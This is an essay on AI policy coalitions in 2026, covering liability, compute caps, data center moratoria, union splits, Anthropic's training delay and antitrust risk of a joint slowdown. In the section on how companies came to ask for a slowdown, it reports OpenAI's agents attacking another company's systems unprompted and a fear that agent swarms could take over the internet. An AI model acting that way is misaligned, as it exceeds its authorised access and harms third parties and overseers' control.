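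Compulsory insurance could extend liability somewhat. An insurer covering the whole $10 trillion would charge at least $10 billion, and the $2 billion safety measure would cut the premium by $5 billion, so the company would have a reason to buy it. The insurer would also have a reason to send inspectors, as fire insurers do. But this works only if the insurer can pay, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that nobody could. The warning is evidence that there is no market for insuring an AI catastrophe, but it is not a forecast, because companies fill such filings with worst cases to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

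Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under a 1957 law, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a large accident at any plant, contribute to a shared fund. The law caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides how to handle damages above the cap. A similar fund would be useful in AI because it would give each company a reason to watch the others. The cap is harder to accept, and Public Citizen has long attacked it as a subsidy to the industry because the public carries the risk above it without being paid for it.

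Another proposal, developed by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is to charge companies for near misses. If the same flaws that could cause a catastrophe also cause smaller accidents, courts could add a large penalty for each accident while the company can still pay. Suppose there are a hundred such accidents for every catastrophe. The 0.1% chance of catastrophe then comes with an average of 0.1 accidents, so a court would have to add $95 billion to the bill for each one to recover the missing $9.5 billion. The principle is sound, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For an accident that did $10 million of damage, that would allow about $90 million, roughly a thousandth of the necessary amount.

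The AI LEAD Act has a more modest answer, which is to make the business that deployed a system pay if the system's developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would give a hospital a reason to buy from a careful, solvent developer. It would not help much after a $10 trillion disaster, since the hospital would have far less money than the developer did. A patient's lawsuit could also bankrupt the hospital for the developer's mistake.

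### Does liability protect the giants from competition?

Start-ups and volunteer developers worry about legal costs. If defending a lawsuit through trial cost $3 million, a $50 million start-up would lose 6% of its value even if it won, while a $500 billion company would barely be affected. The AI LEAD Act would apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product, even for personal use, and the committee's summary mentions no exemption for small or open-source developers. Some of them might stop developing their own models and rent one from a giant company instead, as Mozilla had feared would happen under SB 1047.

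For ordinary products, there are decent replies to the concern that liability would burden small developers. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it can start work, but under liability it mostly pays only if somebody gets hurt. A small developer with few users will usually hurt few people. Bria AI, a developer, endorsed the AI LEAD Act because it wanted clear rules. The act would also treat a business that substantially modifies someone else's model as a developer, which would shift some of the responsibility to that business. This would do little for the original publisher if whoever modified the model is anonymous, because the victim's lawyer will look for someone identifiable to sue.

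Congress could exempt small companies, much as SB 53 reserves most of its duties for those with revenue above $500 million. An exemption would be sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it would make things worse for the largest disasters, because the start-up in the table already has the least to lose. It can expect to pay $50,000 whether its model might do $1 billion of harm or $10 trillion. If it could build or modify a dangerous model, its lack of assets would make it more willing to take the risk.

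Compulsory insurance would solve that problem by making the start-up pay for the risk, but the start-up could not afford a $10 billion premium and would have to stop. Most catastrophic-risk advocates would be content with that, since a company that cannot cover the damage from a dangerous model arguably shouldn't build one. Anti-concentration activists would see insurers deciding who may compete with Google. Requiring insurance only for the most capable models would spare a start-up that sells scheduling software, but only companies that could pay the premium would be able to build those models.

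## Do both want limits on computing power?

Liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, while a limit on computing power could stop a dangerous model from being trained. People in both movements say they want limits, but they mean at least four different things. Some want developers to report to the government when they train a very large model. Some want a legal maximum on the compute anyone may use for training. Many more want a temporary ban on building data centers. Antitrust campaigners want to reduce a few companies' control of chips and cloud computing by breaking the companies up or building public alternatives.

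### Reporting thresholds and training caps

Developers must book chips in advance, so they know roughly how many operations a training run will take long before anyone knows what the model can do. That makes compute a convenient trigger for legal duties. SB 53 uses 10^26 operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations.

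Encode and other catastrophic-risk groups ask for reporting duties so that officials hear about a dangerous model or incident in time to respond. Reporting barely slows training, because a company that spends $100 million on computing can afford the paperwork. Anti-concentration activists have little reason to oppose these duties, but they also have little reason to fight for them, because a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't cover software that screens job applicants or sets rents, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing power to train.

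Thresholds also go out of date. If developers learn each year to get the same performance from a third of the compute, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

MIRI's model treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twenty times that much, so the treaty would end frontier training and forbid even a repeat of GPT-4's 2022 training run. It would also require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry standard in 2023. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need two years at full speed to reach the limit. Anyone trying to exceed it faster would need a cluster big enough for inspectors to find. The treaty also restricts some research, because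 better methods would let developers reach dangerous abilities while staying under the limit.

Limits on computing power would be hard to enforce. A Brookings commentary on a training moratorium argued that the American government lacks the staff and technical means to check compliance, and that companies would immediately go to court. Engineers have since started working on the technical problem. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group developing technology that could make a slowdown possible.

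The demand for a cap on the computing power used to train a model comes almost entirely from catastrophic-risk advocates. A cap would leave Google and Microsoft as large as before, and an employer could do the damage that the AI Now Institute worries about with a model far below the cap.

### Who should own the chips and the cloud?

The AI Now Institute's data center toolkit for federal policymakers proposes structural separation, the antitrust term for preventing one company from owning several stages of a supply chain. Either cloud companies could not sell their own foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on), or the largest technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses. Chip designers such as Nvidia could no longer invest in AI developers. The toolkit would also bar cloud companies from favoring their own products, the problem that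 SB 1047's pricing rules addressed before legislators cut them.

Separating cloud companies from AI development could either reduce or increase frontier training. The big cloud companies pay for AI partly out of profits from other businesses, and without that money developers might train fewer giant models, which catastrophic-risk advocates would welcome. But a cloud company with no model of its own would have a strong incentive to rent chips to anyone who could pay. More developers might then reach the frontier, which these advocates would fear.

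Public compute is easier for both movements to support. AI Now would allow data centers on federal land only if the public owned them and research institutions ran them. Scientists could use them to explore alternatives to the industry's "bigger is better" approach and for other research that needs large computers. AI Now would ban their use for weapons research, predictive policing and immigration enforcement, because it does not trust the state with unlimited computing either. The Future of Life Institute backed SB 1047, which included CalCompute, a public research cluster that California is still planning. But a research cluster would have no noticeable effect on frontier training unless governments spent far more than anyone has proposed.

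### The campaign against data centers

Of these demands, only the ban on building data centers has a mass movement behind it. In 2025 Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter from more than 230 organizations calling for a national moratorium, according to the group's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026). On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, two leaders of the American left, announced a bill to impose one.

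Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gives the purpose as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

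- federal officials approve AI products before release, checking for threats to working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centers do not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- affected communities can reject a data center
- new data centers create union jobs

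One of those laws would also have to end the ban explicitly. No Congress can bind a later one, so Congress could always lift the ban on easier terms. The list is therefore best read as a starting position for negotiation.

Only the first condition has much to do with losing control of AI, but the bill's findings draw on both movements. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out. They quote at length from the pause letter, which had set the two movements against each other three years earlier, in 2023. They also quote Larry Ellison of Oracle saying that AI surveillance will keep citizens "on their best behavior".

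The least noticed part of the bill, a ban on exporting chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, may matter most to catastrophic-risk advocates. Probably no country has such laws at present, so the bill would leave American chip companies with no new data centers to supply at home and no lawful AI customers abroad. On paper, this would nearly freeze the world's supply of American AI computing. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that many of the conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, so the United States would be using its leverage over chips to press its domestic priorities on other countries.

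The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress, both of which Republicans controlled, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her House office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

AI Now holds the Sanders bill up as a strong example, but the institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes two things the bill lacks: a time limit on the ban and a guarantee that federal rules will not override stricter local ones. AI Now argues for national action because developers can respond to local bans by building elsewhere. After a project met opposition in Memphis, for instance, its developer moved it across the state line into Mississippi, where it still affects the air that the same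 people breathe.

In June, Food & Water Watch released a new letter from more than 520 groups alongside the launch of the Stop Data Centers Coalition. According to Food & Water Watch, the signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns against the power of banks. Some members had already won locally, including an Indiana group that said it had helped stop at least a dozen proposed data centers.

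Politicians moved quickly after that. Maine's legislature had already passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed one in July. Weeks later Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had spent years recruiting data centers, paused new grid connections pending an audit. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) attributes the speed to polling. In one series of polls, opposition to a local data center rose from 49% in March to 61% in July.

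On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua banned all data centers. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data center development (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

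Mahoney also overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere else banned construction or halted every planned facility. Some measures only restricted development, and some in Illinois were advisory. The places that voted were also not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organize where they are already angry.

### Does blocking a site slow AI?

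Several organizations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations, and a delayed project may still go ahead. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), from the climate news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Other figures come from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

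| Count | Period | Status | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, from Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren | July to September 2026 | Halted | | $64 billion |
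| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | | $130 billion |

Heatmap's total for the first nine months of 2026 is $260 billion, the full price of projects that would have taken years to build. If builders had spread that spending over four years, it would be $65 billion a year, about 8% of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year. Comparing the full total with one year's spending gives about a third, which overstates how much protesters stopped. Some of the projects would have failed anyway, for lack of electricity or money.

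Heatmap's figure could also be too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, and many governments now pass restrictions before a developer has proposed anything, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports. Projects that developers never propose because of these restrictions are not counted as cancellations.

Measuring by electricity avoids the problem with dollar figures. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that American data centers are forecast to need by 2035. There were far fewer cancellations in 2025 than in 2026.

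Some of the cancelled capacity is moving elsewhere. A developer that withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Training is particularly easy to move because it doesn't require instant responses, so the data center can go wherever there is power. OpenAI is building a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates. Sometimes a project goes ahead despite local opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center started weeks after residents voted against it.

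The largest AI companies also have plenty of computing power already. Even a 20-megawatt site, about the smallest that the Sanders bill's power test would cover, could run about 14,000 H100 chips. At a third of their full speed, those chips would pass MIRI's ceiling in under three days and reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about eight months.

A national ban on building data centers would slow the largest companies more, though it would affect their customers first. Companies use data centers both to train models and to serve them, which means running finished models for users. Serving and everyday research seem to take a growing share of spending, according to Brookings. Suppose a company uses 40 units of computing for training and 60 for serving, and has been quadrupling its training computing every year. If construction stopped, it could still increase that computing two and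 a half times by dropping all its customers, but at the old rate of growth it would reach that limit in about eight months. In practice it would slow down sooner, because it needs revenue from customers.

A strict national ban would restrain frontier training within a year or so, while scattered local bans mostly raise its cost. During a national ban, developers could still improve their methods and the tools that let existing models act on their own. When the ban ended, they could apply several years of better methods to a sudden supply of new chips. Some catastrophic-risk advocates fear this jump, which they call a compute overhang, more than steady growth. Krueger (2026), a University of Montreal professor who helped organize the safety movement's largest American protest that spring, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself, and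 that the way to get one is to target the chips. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, whereas thousands of towns have land for a data center.

### The argument over water

Water is the reason press reports most often give for opposing data centers. At a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, almost two-thirds of the more than 100 speakers raised it. Understanding AI calls the complaint greatly exaggerated and reports that some catastrophic-risk advocates agree.

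Skeptics are right that data centers use a small share of the nation's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. Americans withdraw roughly 300 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so the data centers' direct use for the year equaled less than an hour and a half of national withdrawals. The power plants that supplied them used about twelve times as much, but the combined total was still less than one day's withdrawals.

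Whatever the national average, one big site can use as much water as a small city, which matters in a town whose wells are running low. Developers can install closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the water but usually needs more electricity. That adds to complaints about electricity bills, which have better evidence behind them because utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines on to every customer.

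The dispute erodes some trust within the alliance. A catastrophic-risk advocate who repeats the water claim loses credibility with engineers, and one who corrects it in front of the neighbors seems to side with the developer. The larger problem is that a company can answer complaints about water and bills without changing anything about AI, which would leave fears of superintelligence unaddressed. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Ohio poll commissioned by the American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition that favors building data centers. In the poll, 67% had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18% a favorable one, but those numbers flipped when the data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. An industry group's poll deserves some suspicion, but the finding is plausible.

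### Why unions are on both sides

The American Infrastructure Alliance started in September 2026 with campaigns in seven states. It wants state and local officials to set standards for data centers instead of banning them. Its backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, the data center operator QTS, and five unions representing electricians, plumbers, iron workers, sheet metal workers and insulators. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs".

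Unions are split according to the work their members do. Data centers provide work for electricians now, but the AI they run may later replace workers in other jobs. Spotlight PA (2026) quotes Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades, on the "hell of a lot of construction jobs" that data centers create. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), whose members worry about being replaced, has endorsed the Sanders bill, as has National Nurses United. The AAUP rejects what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight.

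Other unions want limits on AI but have stayed out of the fight over data centers. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, presses states to restrict worker surveillance and medical decisions made without human oversight, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). Its members include unions on both sides of the data center fight, and in June its convention acknowledged the harm AI does to workers while endorsing "responsible data center growth" with union labor.

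In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the veteran organizer Stephen Lerner argues that the building trades are making a mistake by their own standards. Unions represented 80% of construction workers at the end of the Second World War and represent 11% now, although the industry has added almost seven million jobs. Lerner thinks giant projects make this decline worse because union workers take the best-paid jobs on them, non-union contractors take over the ordinary work left behind, and union membership falls when the boom ends. He says this happened when Washington built its subway in the 1970s and 1980s.

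Lerner may be right about the long run, but electricians need work this year. The Sanders bill tries to win over the trades by requiring union labor on any data center built after the ban. They would be giving up jobs they already have for a promise in a bill that Congress hasn't passed. Jacobin suggests a bargain that is easier to reach, in which the trades use their position to demand safety measures and job protection from the AI companies.

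The unions disagree less about rules for AI models than about rules for data centers. An ironworkers' council in California supported SB 1047 in 2024, and the national iron workers' union has now joined OpenAI's coalition. Those positions are compatible, because requiring a developer to test its model doesn't eliminate construction jobs. A training cap as low as MIRI's would threaten those jobs by removing much of the reason to build data centers.

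### Do limits on compute protect the largest companies?

People on both the left and the right fear that compute limits protect incumbents. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder", arguing that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object that a moratorium "rations progress through politics".

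Limiting the supply of something can enrich the people who already own it. New York City limited the number of taxi permits for decades, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. A ban on new data centers would similarly benefit Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own much of the existing capacity. Suppose an established company has 10 gigawatts of capacity and a newcomer has half a gigawatt, with plans to reach five. Without a ban, the established company would go from having 20 times the newcomer's capacity to having twice as much, if it didn't expand. With a ban, it would still have 20 times as much, and the newcomer would have to rent extra computing power from its rival at a price driven up by the shortage.

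A cap on training works differently because it sets the same ceiling for everyone. The largest companies could no longer use their biggest advantage, computing power, to train larger models than their competitors, and a small developer could train a model as large as Google's. The largest companies would still have the models they trained before the cap, which newcomers could not legally match. A cap could reduce that advantage only if it also restricted the use of those older models. The capture argument is weakest against reporting duties, since SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from most of them.

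Supporters of a moratorium have two decent replies. The first is that the ban is supposed to be temporary. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* defends a ban as the only leverage the public has to force democratic control of AI. But a ban puts the most pressure on companies that are desperate to build, and those with the most data centers can wait the longest. The second reply is to combine the ban with rules that make cloud companies charge every customer the same prices, or with AI Now's structural separation. The Sanders bill contains neither, so as written it is open to the objection.

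OpenAI's money has gone toward opposing a ban, which is some evidence that it does not expect a ban to help it. But OpenAI rents much of its computing power and needs new sites to grow. Google owns its data centers and designs its own chips, so it would lose less from a ban.

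## Would a pause restrain the AI companies or protect them?

A ban on new data centers would tend to enrich the companies that already own data centers, and a halt to training new models might do the same. Anti-concentration activists had more reason to suspect this in 2026, when the AI companies began asking to slow down. Whether they are right depends largely on who imposes the slowdown. One company can slow down alone, competitors can agree to slow down together, or a legislature can order them all to.

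It also matters whether development stops or only slows. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) want it to stop, while the companies prefer "pacing". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the term in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a chosen level of capability.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a leading company is 12 weeks of progress ahead of its closest rival and 52 weeks ahead of a newcomer, and all three normally advance at the same rate. The table shows where they would stand after a year and how far the best model available to customers would have advanced.

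| What happens for a year | Leader's lead over its rival | Leader's lead over the newcomer | Progress customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Leader goes at half speed, alone | 14 weeks behind | 26 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Leader and rival agree to go at half speed | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Law puts everyone at half speed | 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 26 weeks |
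| Law forbids anything better than the leader's present model | None | None | None |

If the leading AI company slows down alone, it loses first place, while customers lose little because a rival keeps improving. An agreement between the two protects them from each other but lets a newcomer catch up, so both have a reason to want a law that slows the newcomer too. A law that halves everyone's speed suits the leader best, since it keeps its whole lead and can spend less on defending it. A law that caps how capable models can be erodes that lead, because competitors can catch up to the cap.

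The example leaves out, among other things, that the newcomer may not have the money or chips to continue at full speed. A leader that uses its best model to design the next one may also pull further ahead every month, so a year without any slowdown could be worse for the newcomer than the table suggests. Still, PauseAI and FLI are asking for something close to the ceiling, which would eliminate the leaders' technical advantage, so the suspicion that a slowdown would protect incumbents fits the companies' own proposals better.

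### How the companies came to ask for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute wrote in an essay on using AI to build better AI that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They wanted the option of slowing down later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

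Amodei did so on September 12. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

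His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

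Amodei thought the pause FLI called for in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Catastrophic-risk advocates can fairly reply that a pause would also have given governments time to work out how to verify a slowdown, a problem that was still unsolved when Amodei later wanted a slowdown himself.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But Amodei had also written that the companies would need the government to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations, and that idea was much less well received.

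The idea already had some support in Congress. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the idea, telling a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law.

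President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders would want rules that, if strong, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that his administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from a profitable company. Both objections could be right, because a strict ceiling could ruin companies that have borrowed and spent expecting rapid growth, while an exemption would let the same companies choose a slower speed that suits them.

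Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes an apparent contradiction in their requests for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption to set their own limits on development. The requests are compatible if regulation is years away, but they look less sincere if the companies would lose interest in regulation once they had the exemption.

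### When one company slows down alone

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

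The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days from the group's model of AI progress, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff and their AI tools could keep improving the methods they will use in January.

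If, as the estimate implies, dangerous abilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would have, the profitable ones probably do too. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. This doesn't make the delay a publicity stunt, but the company sacrificed less than the six-week length suggests.

In Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait slows progress more than the training delay does because it recurs, holding up each model's contribution to the next. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. By the same modeling, which is very uncertain,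 that would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Customers would lose little because the company could still sell the model during the wait.

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, because that involves no agreement with a competitor, but its competitors can keep going. Anthropic's institute admitted that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what should happen next. FLI said much the same in 2023, and PauseAI seeks a worldwide halt for the same reason.

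Amodei is more optimistic about what one company can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits had done this, he writes, other companies became much more interested in those practices. This could well work for publishing safety research or hiring outside testers, which cost a company little. A rival has much less reason to copy a delay, because it could use that time to overtake the company that delayed.

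### Why an agreement is legally risky

An agreement to pause solves the problem of rivals who continue, but it raises antitrust questions under the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts divide agreements into two groups. They treat a few kinds as "illegal per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

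The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead warned three months before Amodei's essay that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. His paper, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), cites the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about televised college football, in which the justices wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. The Court still considered the colleges' defense, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it ruled against them. AI companies would find it harder to get the same consideration, since they can build models without agreeing on anything.

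Even if a court heard the companies' reasons for a joint pause, it might not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. AI companies would have to argue that their agreement helps competition. That argument is plausible for shared safety tests, which might make customers more willing to buy AI, but weak for a joint pause.

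Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the other developers. They would then stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the legal risk would be low, but the companies would have little reason to trust each other. If they all signed a contract, courts might condemn it outright. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop work at others. Plaintiffs' best evidence of an agreement would be the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause effective.

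A case against American carmakers shows why competition lawyers distrust agreements to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the companies of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back pollution controls by agreeing not to compete to install better equipment first. They settled without admitting the conspiracy. Unlike the carmakers, who were allegedly delaying a safety technology, AI companies would be delaying a dangerous one, but an outsider might struggle to tell the difference. A slowdown in AI would also delay better defenses against hackers, and companies that were short of money or chips could call a delay a safety measure.

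### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. They want a court order against the agreement, as well as triple damages, which antitrust law allows in order to deter conspiracies.

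The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They argue that Amodei made the offer in his essay and his rivals accepted. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally dangerous.

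The plaintiffs will find it hard to prove an agreement. Courts don't infer one just because competitors do the same thing, and an executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't promised to delay a product. The weeks of private work are better evidence, but only if the companies were discussing how fast to go. Evidence that they were comparing safety tests would be much weaker. Harm to customers is also hard to prove, because a subscriber would have to show how much better ChatGPT would have been without the alleged deal, and Amodei predicted that progress would "still seem fast".

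The plaintiffs also accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. The second concession gives up little, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961, even when they want a law that would hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the largest companies controlled its safety. Catastrophic-risk advocates could endorse his warning that AI could kill everyone, and antitrust campaigners could endorse his objection to private agreements.

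### What an exemption would change

An antitrust "waiver" could mean several things, some of which would not have stopped *Buist*. The federal agencies can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. The table compares the main options, which Felstead (2026) describes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on a suit like *Buist* |
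|---|---|---|
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC | Explain which kinds of cooperation the agencies would judge case by case | None directly, though a judge might find them persuasive |
| A Justice Department business review letter | Give the department's view of one proposed agreement | None directly |
| An amendment to the 1984 law on joint research | Make courts weigh safety agreements that limit output instead of condemning them outright | The suit could continue, but for actual damages instead of triple |
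| An exemption passed by Congress | Make specified kinds of cooperation lawful | Ends the suit, if the companies stayed within the exemption |
| A law that orders companies to slow down | Remove the need for an agreement | Nothing to sue over, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Under the 1984 law, many joint research projects already get case-by-case review and face only ordinary damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause without an amendment. As an example of a full exemption, Felstead cites a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law.

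The guidelines are the easiest to change. The agencies published guidelines on collaborations among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so in March 2026 Felstead hoped he might support new ones. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry about new guidelines. Ferguson's later doubts about the AI companies make a generous version less likely.

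An older statute, the Defense Production Act, would offer more protection than a letter. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defense, supervised by government officials, and companies that keep to its terms have a defense against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An administration that describes an antitrust exemption as a way for leading companies to keep out rivals is unlikely to sponsor a similar agreement for AI.

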